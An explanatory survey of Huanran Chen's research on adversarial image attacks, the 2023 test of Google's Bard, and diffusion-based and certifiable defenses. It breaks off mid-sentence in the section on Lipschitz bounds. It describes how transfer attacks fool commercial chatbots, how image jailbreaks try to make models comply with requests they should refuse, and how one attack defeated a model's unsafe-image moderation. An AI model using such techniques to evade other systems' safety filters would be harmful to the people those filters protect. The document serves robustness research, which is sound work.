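# Huanran Chen's research on adversarial attacks and diffusion-based defenses

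## Who Huanran Chen is and what adversarial robustness means

Huanran Chen is a machine-learning researcher in Jun Zhu's group at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Chen studies adversarial examples, which are inputs slightly and deliberately changed so that an AI model gets them wrong, and defenses whose strength can be proved mathematically. In the standard example, a photograph looks unaltered to a person, but an image classifier (a program that sorts pictures into categories) puts it in the wrong category. Researchers have known about the problem since at least 2014, and it also affected chatbots once they began to accept images.

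### Career and papers

Chen spent 2022 in research internships, first at the Beijing Institute of Technology, then at Peking University, and from November in Zhu's group at Tsinghua. Early papers from that group still list Chen under the Beijing institute, but according to a footnote on the first, Chen did the work at Tsinghua. Chen's personal page, which is undated, lists Chen as an incoming PhD student under Zhu. The newest first-hand evidence of Chen's position is a paper on training language models by Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Nexus*, whose latest version is dated November 2026. It lists Chen under both Tsinghua and ByteDance Seed, the AI research arm of the company behind TikTok. Chen did that work at ByteDance Seed.

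In a statement of aims on the same personal page, Chen asks whether the current way of building AI has flaws that larger models will not fix, and names adversarial examples as a possible one.

Most of this research appears in five papers, and Chen is first author of four. *Rethinking Model Ensemble in Transfer-based Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, March 2023) described the Common Weakness Attack, a way of computing altered images that fool models the attacker has never inspected. It appeared at ICLR 2024, one of the field's main conferences. In May 2023, Chen, Dong and colleagues turned to defense in *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model*, which built a classifier out of an image generator and appeared at ICML 2024. Chen is second author, after Yinpeng Dong, of *How Robust is Google's Bard to Adversarial Image Attacks?* (September 2023), a test of Google's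 chatbot presented at a workshop of the NeurIPS 2023 conference.

In February 2024 the group went back to the classifier to prove how robust it is, in *Diffusion Models are Certifiably Robust Classifiers* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2024). The paper came out at NeurIPS 2024, and dblp's bibliography page *Huanran Chen* lists it under its first title, *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Certifiably Robust Classifier*. The fifth paper, first posted in January 2025, moves from images to text. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) studies how language models and their safety filters hold up against the strongest possible attacker. Its latest version links to its reviews on OpenReview, a public peer-review site. Some of its ideas had already appeared in a NeurIPS 2024 workshop paper, *DiffTextPure*.

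The attack has roots in two papers from 2022. In *Bootstrap Generalization Ability from Loss Landscape Perspective*, Chen, Shao and colleagues (2022) worked on making image classifiers handle unfamiliar kinds of pictures, and they took third place in a competition on that problem. In *T-SEA*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2022) attacked object detectors, the programs that locate people or cars in a picture. Chen is one of three equal first authors of *T-SEA*, which appeared at CVPR 2023.

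The idea behind the first of these recurs through much of Chen's later work. A model's loss measures how wrong it is, and training searches for settings that make the loss low. In *Loss Landscape and Generalization*, slides for ICLR 2024, Chen explains the intuition by imagining the loss on new data as a slightly shifted copy of the loss on the training data. A small shift raises the loss much less at the bottom of a wide, flat valley than in a narrow crevice. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) later looked for such valleys in language models in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, and the *Nexus* paper applies a companion idea from the Common Weakness Attack to training language models. These are a fraction of Chen's output, as the author index *Huanran Chen* lists at least 35 papers from 2022 to 2026.

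### Budgets, access and transfer

A digital colour image is a grid of pixels, each with three numbers from 0 to 255 for red, green and blue. The perturbation budget is the largest change an attacker may make to them. Under a budget of 16/255, each number may move by at most 16 of the 255 steps, so a value of 100 can end up anywhere from 84 to 116. (The fraction comes from rescaling the range to run from 0 to 1.) In symbols, if $x_{nat}$ is the natural image and $x$ the altered one,

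$$\|x - x_{nat}\|_\infty \le \epsilon, \qquad \epsilon = 16/255,$$

where the ℓ∞ norm on the left is simply the largest change to any single value. The budget does not restrict how many values move. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 of them, and the attacker may nudge every one in whichever direction does the most damage.

Chen's papers use two other measures. The ℓ2 norm is the overall length of the change, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each value. A word can't be moved by 16 steps, so for text the ℓ0 measure counts the tokens (the words or word fragments that a language model processes) that the attacker replaces.

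An attacker's options within the budget depend on access to the model. In the white-box case, the attacker knows the model and its defense completely and can calculate the gradient, which gives the direction to change each pixel value to make the right answer less probable. The attacker takes a small step in that direction, trims the result to fit the budget, and repeats. In the black-box case, the attacker cannot see inside the model. The attacker can send the target many trial images and learn from its answers, though Huang and colleagues point out that frequent queries may give the attack away. Another option is a transfer attack, in which the attacker computes the adversarial example on openly available surrogate models and then uses it on the target.

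Transfer attacks succeed often enough to be a practical concern. The usual explanation is that models trained for the same task on similar pictures come to rely on many of the same cues, so a change that spoils those cues for one model tends to spoil them for another. Chen's papers make this more precise with an analogy to training. Chen and colleagues write the attacker's real goal as

$$\min_x \; \mathbb{E}_{f \in \mathcal{F}}\big[L(f(x), y)\big] \quad \text{within the budget},$$

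where $\mathcal{F}$ is the set of all models that might be the target, $y$ is the correct label, and $L$ can be the log-probability that model $f$ gives to that label. The attacker has only a handful of surrogates, and so minimizes the average over those. This is the position of anyone who trains a model on a limited set of examples and hopes it will work on new ones, except that the roles have switched: the models are now the data, and the image is what gets trained. An adversarial example can overfit. It may exploit quirks of the surrogates that no other model shares.

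*T-SEA* uses a result from learning theory to identify what should help an attack work on new models. With high probability, the gap between performance on the training material and performance on new material is at most of the order of $\sqrt{\log c / N}$, where $N$ is the amount of training material and $c$ measures the complexity of what is being trained. An attacker should therefore use more surrogates and more images, or keep the adversarial pattern simple. Huang and colleagues had only one detector, so they made many randomly altered variants of it. They also varied the training pictures and blanked out random parts of the pattern, a patch laid over the objects to be hidden. They measured success by the drop in mean average precision, a detection score out of 100. With YOLO v2 as the surrogate, an earlier method's patch lowered the average score of seven other detectors to 36.46, and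 the *T-SEA* patch lowered it to 9.16.

With YOLO v3 as the surrogate, though, the average was still 40.28, so the result depends a good deal on which model the attacker starts from. The theoretical bound assumes that the training material is a random sample of what the attack will later face, and perturbed copies of one detector are hardly a random sample of all detectors. The bound is therefore a reason to try these methods, but the evidence that they work comes from the measurements.

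### Upper and lower bounds on robustness

Suppose a classifier labels 100 test images correctly, and the strongest attack anyone has tried makes it mislabel 40 of them. Its robust accuracy, the share still classified correctly under the attacks tried, is 60%. The remaining 60 images are not necessarily safe, because a failed attack shows only that this attack found no altered version that fools the classifier. Even a 32 by 32 pixel color image has 3,072 values, and under a budget of 8/255 each can take up to 17 settings. That allows roughly $10^{3780}$ altered versions, too many for any search to check.

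Worst-case robustness is the share of inputs for which no adversarial example exists within the budget at all. Robust accuracy is an upper bound on it, and a better attack can only push that bound down. A proof approaches from the other side. If a theorem guarantees that no change within the budget can alter the correct prediction on 35 of the 100 images, then those 35 are safe even against attacks that nobody has invented yet. Some of the rest may be safe too, beyond the reach of the proof. So certified accuracy, the share of inputs that are both correct and covered by a proof at the given budget, is a lower bound:

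$$\text{certified accuracy} \;\le\; \text{worst-case robustness} \;\le\; \text{robust accuracy}.$$

In the example, the true figure is between 35% and 60% if the attack and the proof use the same budget, measured in the same way.

In the language-model paper, Chen and colleagues say that a white-box result is too optimistic as an estimate of worst-case robustness but cautious as an estimate of robustness against ordinary attackers, since someone who knows less about a system should not do better than someone who knows everything. They also warn that a defense with random steps can obstruct the attacker's search without removing the adversarial examples. The upper bound then stays high even though the system is still vulnerable, which makes a lower bound much more valuable.

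### Three defenses

In adversarial training, developers repeatedly attack the model during training and correct its errors on the resulting adversarial examples. Chen and colleagues describe this as the most effective defense in the literature, but say the model tends to resist only the kind of attack it trained on. For example, a classifier trained to resist small changes to every pixel may do badly on images altered in other ways.

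Diffusion purification puts a cleaning step in front of an ordinary classifier. It relies on a diffusion model, the type of generative model behind many image generators. To train one, developers take a real image $x_0$ and mix in random Gaussian noise $\epsilon$ (here the noise, no longer the budget) at many different strengths,

$$x_t = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\, x_0 + \sigma_t\, \epsilon,$$

where $\sigma_t$ grows relative to $\sqrt{\alpha_t}$ as the step $t$ increases, until almost nothing of the image remains. A neural network learns to predict the noise from the noisy image. Starting from pure noise and removing a little at each step, the network can then produce a new picture. Purification uses only part of this process: add enough noise to the suspicious input to drown the attacker's change, remove the noise with the diffusion model, and pass the result to the classifier.

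Purification works less well than it first appeared to. By attacking with the exact gradient through the whole procedure, Chen and colleagues reduced the measured robust accuracy of DiffPure, the best-known method of this kind, from 71.29% to 44.53% at a perturbation budget of 8/255. They observed that the purified image still showed the right kind of object but retained traces of the perturbation, and that the classifier was as fragile as ever. The accuracy fell without any change to DiffPure because accuracy measured against a particular attack is only an upper bound on a defense's robustness.

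Randomized smoothing is the defense that comes with a proof. Make many copies of the input, add fresh Gaussian noise of strength $\sigma$ to each, classify every copy, and return the class with the most votes. Let $p$ be the share of noisy copies that get the right class. With two classes, the vote cannot change under any perturbation whose ℓ2 length is below

$$R = \sigma \times \Phi^{-1}(p).$$

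$R$ is the certified radius. $\Phi^{-1}$, the inverse of the bell curve's cumulative distribution, converts a share into a number of standard deviations, so 0.5 becomes 0 and 0.99 becomes about 2.33. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p = 0.99$, the radius is 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16.

The formula follows from a fact that Chen and colleagues take from earlier work. When the input moves by a length $d$, $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ can fall by at most $d/\sigma$, whatever network is used. In the worked case it starts at 2.33. A change of length 1 can lower it by at most 2, to 0.33, which is a share of about 63%, so the right class still wins. At length 1.16 it may reach 0, an even split, and the guarantee ends. With more than two classes, the radius is $\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$, where $p_A$ is the share of the winning class and $p_B$ that of the runner-up. Setting $p_B = 1 -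 p_A$ gives the simpler formula.

In practice, researchers estimate $p$ from a sample of noisy copies and use a cautious lower limit in the formula, so certifying a large radius takes many copies. Even if the classifier labels all 1,000 copies in a sample correctly, they can say with 99.9% confidence only that $p$ is at least 0.993, which gives a radius of about 1.23 at $\sigma = 0.5$. Raising $\sigma$ helps only as long as the classifier can handle the noise. A value of 0.5 is half the distance from black to white, and a classifier trained on clean pictures does poorly on images that noisy, whereas a diffusion model is trained on noisy images.

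A radius of 1.16 is also small compared with the budgets that attackers use. On a picture of 32 by 32 pixels, it covers every change of up to 5 steps per colour value. On a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, moving every value by a single step produces a change of length 1.52, which is outside the guarantee, and a budget of 16 steps (16/255) allows lengths up to about 24.

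## The Common Weakness Attack and the 2023 test of Google's Bard

Attacks on several surrogate models at once usually average the models' losses, or the raw scores they assign to each category. Limited computing power keeps the number of surrogates small, so the altered image easily overfits to them. Chen and colleagues designed the Common Weakness Attack to make better use of the few surrogates available.

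In *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, Liu, Chen (joint first author) and colleagues (2024) later found that adding more surrogates causes a different problem. When they averaged many models, the gradients pointed in conflicting directions and cancelled out, until the combined gradient was close to zero and the image stopped changing.

### Flat regions and nearby optima

The theory behind the attack asks what determines the loss on an unseen model. Let $x$ be the altered image, and let $p_i$ be the nearest image at which the attack on model $f_i$ can't be improved by any small change, which the paper calls that model's optimum. The slope of the loss is zero at $p_i$, so close to it the loss depends mainly on curvature. A second-order expansion gives the average loss over all possible target models as approximately

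$$\mathbb{E}\Big[L(f_i(p_i), y) + \tfrac{1}{2}(x-p_i)^\top H_i\,(x-p_i)\Big],$$

where the Hessian $H_i$ is the table of second derivatives, which describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Lower values are better for the attacker.

Chen and colleagues set the first term aside, citing earlier results that local optima in neural networks are nearly as good as the global one. (Those results concern the training of a network's weights, so their use here is an analogy.) They then bound the second term, leaving out the factor of one half:

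$$\mathbb{E}\big[(x-p_i)^\top H_i (x-p_i)\big] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\big[\|H_i\|_F\big]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\|x-p_i\|_2^2\big].$$

The first factor is the average sharpness of the loss, measured by the overall size of the Hessian. The second is the average squared distance from the image to each model's own optimum. Chen and coauthors call an image a common weakness when both are small.

An invented example shows why the average loss over surrogate models can miss differences that matter for an unseen model. Assume each model's loss exceeds its minimum by ½ × curvature × distance², where distance is measured from the current input to that model's optimum. In a narrow valley with curvature 8, two surrogates have optima 0.1 away on either side of the input, so their average excess loss is 0.04. In a wide valley with curvature 2, their optima are 0.2 away and the average is also 0.04, so the average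 doesn't distinguish the two valleys. An unseen model whose optimum is 0.5 away would have an excess loss of 1.0 in the narrow valley but 0.25 in the wide one. Distance also matters, because an unseen optimum 1 away would give an excess loss of 1.0 even in the wide valley.

The attack therefore searches for flat regions where the surrogates' gradients point in similar directions. It uses gradient similarity as a proxy for closeness to the optima because that closeness is hard to optimize directly.

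### How far the theory holds

The bound on the loss assumes that sharpness and distance are uncorrelated across models. If sharper models tend to have more distant optima, the bound can fail. Suppose half of the models have a sharpness and squared distance of 1, and the other half have 3 for both. The average of the products is 5, but the product of the averages is 4. Chen and colleagues argue that the two quantities can be treated as independent because one describes the shape of the landscape and the other its displacement. This is plausible, but they do not measure the correlation.

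The step from distance to gradient alignment is weaker. Near an optimum, a model's gradient $g_i$ is roughly $H_i(x-p_i)$, so small gradients mean short distances unless the landscape is very flat. With $M$ as the largest value of $\|H_i^{-1}\|_F^2$, the proof in the appendix runs

$$\sum_i \|x-p_i\|_2^2 \;\le\; M\sum_i \|g_i\|_2^2 \;=\; M\Big[\big\|\textstyle\sum_i g_i\big\|_2^2 - 2\sum_{j<i} g_i\cdot g_j\Big].$$

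The paper then drops the first term in the bracket, because the gradients add up to zero at the best point for the whole ensemble. What remains gets smaller as the gradients align. But dropping the term is justified only at such a point, where the dot products can't add up to more than zero. Elsewhere the shortened bound fails. If two surrogates have identical, non-zero gradients, they are perfectly aligned, yet the bound would put a negative upper limit on a squared distance. An attack spends most of its time at points where the gradients have not cancelled, and it may finish at the edge of the perturbation budget, where they need not cancel. $M$ also grows as the landscape flattens, so flatness and alignment have opposing effects on the bound. The theorem is better read as a motivation for the method than as a guarantee.

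The measurements are also mixed. In the paper's plots, the loss around the finished images was flatter than with an ordinary averaging attack, and the models' optima were closer together. But alignment hardly changed. The similarity between surrogate and target gradients rose from 0.024 to 0.032, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle. Yet the part of the method that encourages alignment produced nearly all of the gain on adversarially trained models. Averaged over the eight tested, it reached 74% success by itself, against 36% for the part that seeks flatness and 77% for the two together. A simpler explanation might be that this part takes the surrogates one at a time and gives their gradients equal length, so that no model dominates.

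Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack*, approach transfer from another side. They define an adversarial example's transferability error as the gap between its average loss over all possible models and the highest average loss that any image within the budget could reach. (In their convention the attacker wants a high loss.) For a squared loss, the error is

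$$\text{best possible loss} \;-\; \big(\bar f(x)-y\big)^2 \;-\; \mathrm{Var}\,f(x),$$

where $\bar f(x)$ is the models' average prediction. The middle term, which they call vulnerability, is large when the average prediction is far from the truth. The last, diversity, is large when the models disagree. An attacker would like both to be large, but they trade off against each other.

This is somewhat at odds with a method that looks for a weakness the models share, but the conflict is probably minor. In experiments with 54 small networks, Yao and colleagues found that the variance was about a tenth the size of the loss, so most of the effect came from vulnerability. A high average loss also doesn't mean that an image fools many models, since one that badly fools half of them and doesn't affect the rest scores well on diversity. Yao and colleagues recommend using more surrogates, and more varied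 ones. They also cite a 2024 analysis by Fan and colleagues, which found that flatness alone does not explain transfer.

### Results on classifiers and detectors

Chen and colleagues tested the attack on 31 image classifiers: 16 with ordinary training, eight with adversarial training and seven with other defenses. They used 1,000 photographs and changed each pixel value by at most 16/255 of its range. The surrogates were four ordinary networks and two adversarially trained ones. The Common Weakness Attack succeeded more than 99% of the time on most of the ordinary classifiers when combined with the spectrum simulation attack, an earlier method that varies the image's frequency content.

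The Common Weakness Attack's advantage was greatest on the adversarially trained models, where average success rose from 37% with a standard averaging attack to 77%. Most of this gain depended on having models similar to the targets among the surrogates. With only ordinary surrogates, the standard attack averaged 35% and the Common Weakness Attack 37%. This fits the paper's explanation that one surrogate resembling the target is very useful, but the others overwhelm it in a plain average. The result is strong evidence that the method makes good use of a well-chosen surrogate, but much weaker evidence that it defeats adversarial training in general.

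The combined attack succeeded on 97.5% of images against DiffPure, the diffusion purification method, but the Common Weakness Attack accounts for only part of that result. The standard averaging attack already succeeded on 76.0%, and with ordinary surrogates the spectrum simulation attack did slightly better alone (96.0%) than in combination (95.0%). The perturbation budget mattered far more. At 4/255, which the paper describes as the usual setting for testing many defenses, the combined attack's success rate fell to 33.2%, below the 40.4% of an older method.

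For object detectors, Chen and colleagues computed a single printed-style patch on two surrogates, YOLOv3 and YOLOv5, and measured how well eight detectors still found people. Mean average precision fell to 9.85, compared with 31.48 for a patch computed by plain averaging. Those figures include the two surrogates, but the gap is just as wide on the six detectors that the attack had not used, where the averages work out at 12.4 and 37.4. The new patch also hid people from each surrogate better than a patch computed on that surrogate alone, which suggests that it carried over better to new pictures too.

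### The Bard study

Dong and colleagues tested whether the attack would also work on Google's Bard (since renamed Gemini), a chatbot that, unlike an image classifier, writes free text and may refuse to answer. Between 10 and 15 September 2023, they asked Bard to describe 100 photographs they had altered within a budget of 16/255. They counted an attack as successful only if Bard got the main object wrong, not if it merely invented details, named the wrong colours or miscounted objects. In one successful attack, Bard described a panda's face as a painting of a woman's face.

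They then gave the same 100 images to three other chatbots: Microsoft's Bing Chat, Baidu's ERNIE Bot and, in October, OpenAI's GPT-4V.

| System | Main object wrong | Refused | Wrong on unaltered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bard | 22% | 5% | 0% |
| GPT-4V | 45% | 0% | 0% |
| Bing Chat | 26% | 30% | 2% |
| ERNIE Bot | 86% | 0% | 4% |

With 100 images, the 95% confidence interval for Bard's error rate runs from about 15% to 31%. The authors call Bard the most robust of the four, but it got only four fewer images wrong than Bing Chat. Refusals also complicate the ranking. Bing Chat refused 30 images after noticing noise in them and got 26 of the remaining 70 wrong, or 37%, while Bard got 22 of 95 wrong, or 23%. Whether a refusal counts as a successful defense depends on the use, because it prevents a false description but leaves the user without an answer. GPT-4V never refused but tended to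 give vague descriptions, which the authors give as the reason for its higher error rate.

The 22% came from an attack on image embeddings, the lists of numbers into which a vision encoder turns a picture before the language model uses it. The aim was to push the altered image's embedding as far as possible from the original's. A second attack worked on complete image-and-text models and tried to make them produce a chosen false sentence. It succeeded on Bard only 10% of the time. Dong and colleagues suggest that vision encoders resemble one another across systems, while Bard's language model was probably much larger than, and quite different from, the open ones they had used as surrogates. An embedding attack needs only the first resemblance, because a language model that receives the wrong picture will describe the wrong picture. The explanation is reasonable, but the comparison does not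 isolate it. The text attack also had a harder goal, since it aimed at one particular sentence. (The authors chose this because an image has many correct descriptions, and making one of them unlikely leaves the others available.)

A smaller test varied the number of surrogate encoders on 20 images. Single encoders fooled Bard on none or one of the images, pairs on two or three, and all three together on four. This trend agrees with the theory, but with only 20 images, a gap as large as four against none arises by chance roughly one time in ten, so the test can't show how much a third encoder adds. It also doesn't compare the Common Weakness Attack with plain averaging. In a separate comparison on Bard in the attack paper, at the larger budget of 32/255, adding the Common Weakness Attack to the spectrum simulation attack raised the rate of wrong descriptions from 20% to 28%, a difference of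 eight images in a hundred that chance could also explain.

The altered images that fooled Bard still fooled it when the researchers reworded the request. Bard's filters for faces and for violent or sexual images also failed on some altered images.

### Which defenses suit large models

Dong and colleagues doubt that adversarial training is practical for models of this size. It protects mainly against the kind of attack used in training, often makes training take about ten times as long, and tends to lower accuracy on ordinary inputs. They favour defenses that process the image before it reaches the model, since a developer can add these to an existing system without retraining it. Their examples are diffusion purification and a likelihood-based method from the group's work on diffusion classifiers.

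The group's own attack results make that recommendation hard to accept as it stands. At 16/255, the same budget as in the Bard study, the combined attack got past DiffPure on 97.5% of images. With only ordinary surrogates it still succeeded on 95.0%, while its success rate on the adversarially trained XCiT-L12 was 22.6%. Adversarial training, which the group considers impractical, therefore held up much better than the preprocessing it considers promising. DiffPure did resist better at the smaller budget, and the cost argument against adversarial training still stands. But the case for preprocessing rests mainly on convenience, and it needs a purifier that withstands larger changes than DiffPure did.

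### Later measurements on commercial models

Bard, GPT-4V and the other systems in the study date from 2023. The group's own follow-up was the scaling study, in which Liu and colleagues varied the number of surrogates from 1 to 64. They set a harder task: the target had to see a particular object, such as a cat or a ship, that was not in the picture. On image classifiers, success followed

$$\text{success rate} = \alpha \log T + C,$$

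where $T$ is the number of surrogates, and $\alpha$ and $C$ depend on the target. Each doubling of the ensemble therefore adds about the same number of percentage points, until success approaches 100% and the line has to flatten. The formula is a fit to the data. The accompanying theory assumes that surrogates are independent random draws from all possible models, and the authors acknowledge that theirs were not.

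With 12 openly available vision encoders and a perturbation budget of 16/255, they made GPT-4o mention the false object in 52% to 99% of cases, depending on the object, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 42% to 91%. At 8/255, the range for GPT-4o was 22% to 58%. This test is looser than the one used on Bard because a description that mentions the false object counts as a success even if it also names the real one.

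The original method looks much weaker in a comparison on 2026 models. In Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy's *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026), an attack succeeded only if it made the chatbot describe a different photograph that the attacker had chosen. The combined attack from the Bard study succeeded 6% of the time on GPT-5, 4% on Gemini 3.5 Flash and 7% on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Their own attack, which also never queried the target, reached 93%, 81% and 64%. Making a chatbot describe a chosen picture is far harder than causing any wrong answer, so the low figures do not mean that chatbots have improved since Bard's 22%, but the gap between the two attacks does suggest that attack methods have improved.

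Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *One Attack to Fool Them All*, tested ten commercial models on a similar task with 1,000 image pairs. Their newest attack had an average success rate of 77.1%, with 77.2% on GPT-5.4, 81.6% on Claude 4.6 and 80.9% on Gemini 3.1. On six of the models, reducing the perturbation budget from 16/255 to 8/255 lowered average success from 81.4% to 47.7%. Extra reasoning did not reliably protect the models. On GPT-5.5, success rose from 64% without reasoning to 70% with high reasoning effort. In content moderation, the attack reduced the share of unsafe images that Claude Opus 4.8 detected from 65.7% to 1.0%.

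Exact percentages from such studies should be read with care. Both tested an older method called M-Attack, for which Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy report 96% on GPT-5 and 9% on Claude Sonnet 4.6, while Nie and colleagues report 29.1% on GPT-5.4 and 42.8% on Claude 4.6. The studies tested different model versions, and their language-model judges used different thresholds for counting two descriptions as similar enough. The stricter threshold used by Nie and colleagues could explain their lower figure for GPT, but not their higher one for Claude. In both studies, transfer attacks with small changes still worked on commercial models, often on most of the images tried.

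There are some signs that newer models are harder to fool. In *On Success and Simplicity* (2026), models had to judge whether a picture matched its caption. An attack that altered both fooled the small GPT-4.1 models about 69% of the time and the small GPT-5 models 33% to 47% of the time.

Image jailbreaks, which make a model comply with requests it should refuse, have been harder to transfer between models. *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (2024) reports many attempts to compute one image that would jailbreak many models, with very little success on models outside the ensemble used to compute it. Transfer partly succeeded between models that started from identical settings and differed only in some later training. The paper expresses doubt that larger ensembles would be enough. These findings are compatible with the Bard results because an attacker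 can cause a wrong description by disturbing only the vision encoder, whereas a jailbreak has to steer what the language model does with the encoder's output, which is where systems differ most.

The failure may not be permanent. *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) attributes earlier failures to spiky loss landscapes, which made the images overfit their surrogate model, and reports much better transfer after smoothing the landscape. This idea is close to the flatness argument of the Common Weakness Attack. Success still depends heavily on the target model. In tests with *PHANTOM* (2026), a large collection of jailbreak attempts that combine images and text, success rates were far lower on Claude Opus 4.6 than on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

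## Classifying images with a diffusion model, and proving the result robust

Diffusion purification still passes the image to an ordinary classifier, which is as fragile as before. In 2023, Chen and colleagues replaced that classifier with the diffusion model itself. Their method, the Robust Diffusion Classifier, needs no training on adversarial examples.

### The Robust Diffusion Classifier

The method needs a class-conditional diffusion model, which removes noise from a picture given a label such as "cat" or "ship". The restored picture is usually closer to the original with the right label than with a wrong one, so the classifier picks the label that gives the closest match.

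Before making that comparison, the program adjusts the input. Adversarial changes tend to make a picture less typical of natural images, so the program searches near the input $x$ for an image $\hat{x}$ that the diffusion model assigns a higher likelihood, without using any label. It limits how much each pixel value can change, because an unrestricted search could end at a picture of something else.

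The program then adds noise to $\hat{x}$ at many strengths, has the network reconstruct the image under each class $y$, and measures the squared error. Each class gets the score

$$s_y = -\sum_t w_t\, \mathbb{E}_\epsilon\big[\|h(x_t, \sigma_t, y) - \hat{x}\|_2^2\big],$$

where $x_t$ is the copy with noise of strength $\sigma_t$, $h$ is the network's reconstruction, and $w_t$ is the weight of that noise level. With suitable weights, and up to a constant, this score is the evidence lower bound (ELBO), a computable lower bound on the log-probability of the image given the class.

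The last step treats these bounds as if they were the log-probabilities themselves. If all classes are equally common, Bayes' theorem gives

$$p(y \mid \hat{x}) = \frac{e^{s_y}}{\sum_{k} e^{s_k}}.$$

With three classes and scores of −1, −2 and −3, the exponentials are 0.368, 0.135 and 0.050, and dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Only the differences between scores affect these probabilities, so making the picture equally harder to reconstruct under every class doesn't change them. To change the predicted label, an attacker has to make a wrong label fit better than the right one.

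Substituting bounds for log-probabilities is exact only if the gap between the two is the same for every class. In the 2024 follow-up, Chen and colleagues also found that accuracy depends heavily on the weights. With the weights that the ELBO derivation prescribes, a diffusion classifier got 44.53% of unaltered images right on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32 by 32 pixel pictures in ten classes. With the weights that the diffusion model's developers had used in training, it got 94.92% right, although Bayes' theorem does not quite justify using those weights.

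Chen and colleagues tested the Robust Diffusion Classifier on 512 CIFAR-10 test images. It classified 89.85% of the unaltered images correctly, and its robust accuracy at a perturbation budget of 8/255 was 75.67%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 72% to 79%. The best adversarially trained model of the time reached 70.90%, which is 4.77 points lower, or about 24 images.

The classifier was also more robust than adversarially trained models to types of attack not seen in training. This result is more distinctive, because adversarial training is weakest against such attacks, while a diffusion model isn't trained against any particular attack.

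### Stronger attacks on diffusion defenses

Like any robust accuracy, 75.67% is only an upper bound on the diffusion classifier's worst-case accuracy, and it may be a loose one. The classifier runs a large network many times, with fresh random noise each time, so its gradients are noisy and take a lot of compute. An adversarially trained classifier runs once, without randomness, which makes it much easier to attack properly. Its 70.90% is probably closer to its true worst case than 75.67% is to the diffusion classifier's.

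Chen and colleagues knew of the problem and designed several adaptive attacks, which are built for a particular defense. But they used exact gradients only against a reduced version of the defense, whose preliminary search takes a single step and whose robust accuracy was 69.53%. This version is also weaker, so the lower accuracy could come from the exact gradients or from the missing search steps.

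Such numbers fell sharply for diffusion purification when attacks computed gradients differently. DiffPure's original evaluation used the adjoint method, which reconstructs gradients with a numerical solver to save memory. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Lee and Kim, 2023) instead differentiated through a shortened version of the denoising process. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, DiffPure's robust accuracy fell from 74.38% to 46.84%, and that of GDMP, another diffusion purifier, fell from 75.59% to 24.06%.

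The attack algorithm also mattered. DiffPure's robust accuracy was 63.60% under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, nearly 17 points higher than under a simpler attack that averaged its gradients over 20 random runs. Lee and Kim also tested SODEF, a defense that doesn't use diffusion. It had seemed to raise a classifier's robust accuracy from 53.69% to 57.76%, but with direct gradients they measured 49.28%, lower than without SODEF.

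*DiffAttack* (Kang, Song and Li, 2023) solved the memory problem differently, by storing the intermediate images and recomputing the process one segment at a time. Memory use then hardly grew with the number of steps. The attack also has a second objective, which pushes the images in the denoising phase away from their counterparts in the noising phase. This supplies a useful gradient at intermediate steps, where the signal from the final classifier may have faded. The attack lowered DiffPure's robust accuracy from 70.64% to 46.88% with one classifier and from 71.29% to 45.31% with a larger one. On ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in 1,000 classes, it lowered robust accuracy at 4/255 from 40.93% to 28.13% for a standard network.

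Chen's exact-gradient test had put DiffPure at 44.53%, so three groups using different methods had all arrived at about 45%. However, all three counted a purifier as successful if it handled the final image correctly in a single random run. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) point out in *DiffHammer* that this underestimates the risk when an attacker can submit the same image again. If an altered image fools the system in 20% of runs, a single run will usually miss the problem, but an attacker who submits the image ten times has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once.

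Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) applied this stricter standard in *DiffBreak* and corrected errors they had found in earlier gradient code. Robustness dropped below 17.19%, though this figure isn't directly comparable with the 45% because part of the drop comes from the stricter definition. Taking a majority vote over many purified copies restored some robustness. Kassis and colleagues then used low-frequency perturbations, which change neighbouring pixels together in smooth patterns, and reduced purification's robustness to about 0%, even with the vote.

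These re-evaluations attacked purifiers, so they don't show how far the 75.67% would fall. There is still some reason for concern, because the Robust Diffusion Classifier has the same long, random computation. Kassis and colleagues also argue that an accurate gradient attack on a purifier works by steering the diffusion model itself, which is the only network in the Robust Diffusion Classifier. For DiffPure, *ADBM* (2024) recommends full gradients with many random samples and many attack steps, and argues that the heavy computation is justified because it avoids false security. The same kind of evaluation would suit the diffusion classifier.

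Some independent evidence also supports it. *Struggle with Adversarial Defense?* (2024) describes a separate classifier built on the image generator Stable Diffusion. A 40-step white-box attack with a budget of 0.05 (nearly 13/255) reduced its accuracy from 89.44% to 42.30%, and reduced the accuracy of every other model in the comparison to zero. However, the other models had ordinary training, and such models nearly always fail under white-box attack.

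### A limit on how fast the answer can change

In the 2024 paper, Chen and colleagues set out to prove that the diffusion classifier is robust, which no series of attacks can establish. They started with the classifier's Lipschitz constant $L$, the maximum rate at which its output can change as the image changes. If an attacker changes the image by an ℓ2 distance $d$, no class probability can change by more than $L \times d$.

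For an ordinary neural network, $L$ may be astronomically large. The diffusion classifier has a structural advantage, which shows up when one expands the squared error in its score:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\|h\|_2^2\big] + \|x\|_2^2 - 2\,\mathbb{E}[h]^\top x.$$

The middle term is the same for every class and cancels out. The other two contain the network's output only as an average over Gaussian noise. Since every pixel of the reconstruction lies between 0 and 1, that average can't jump, however erratic the network is on individual inputs: a small shift of the image barely alters the cloud of noisy copies over which the average runs. The theorem gives

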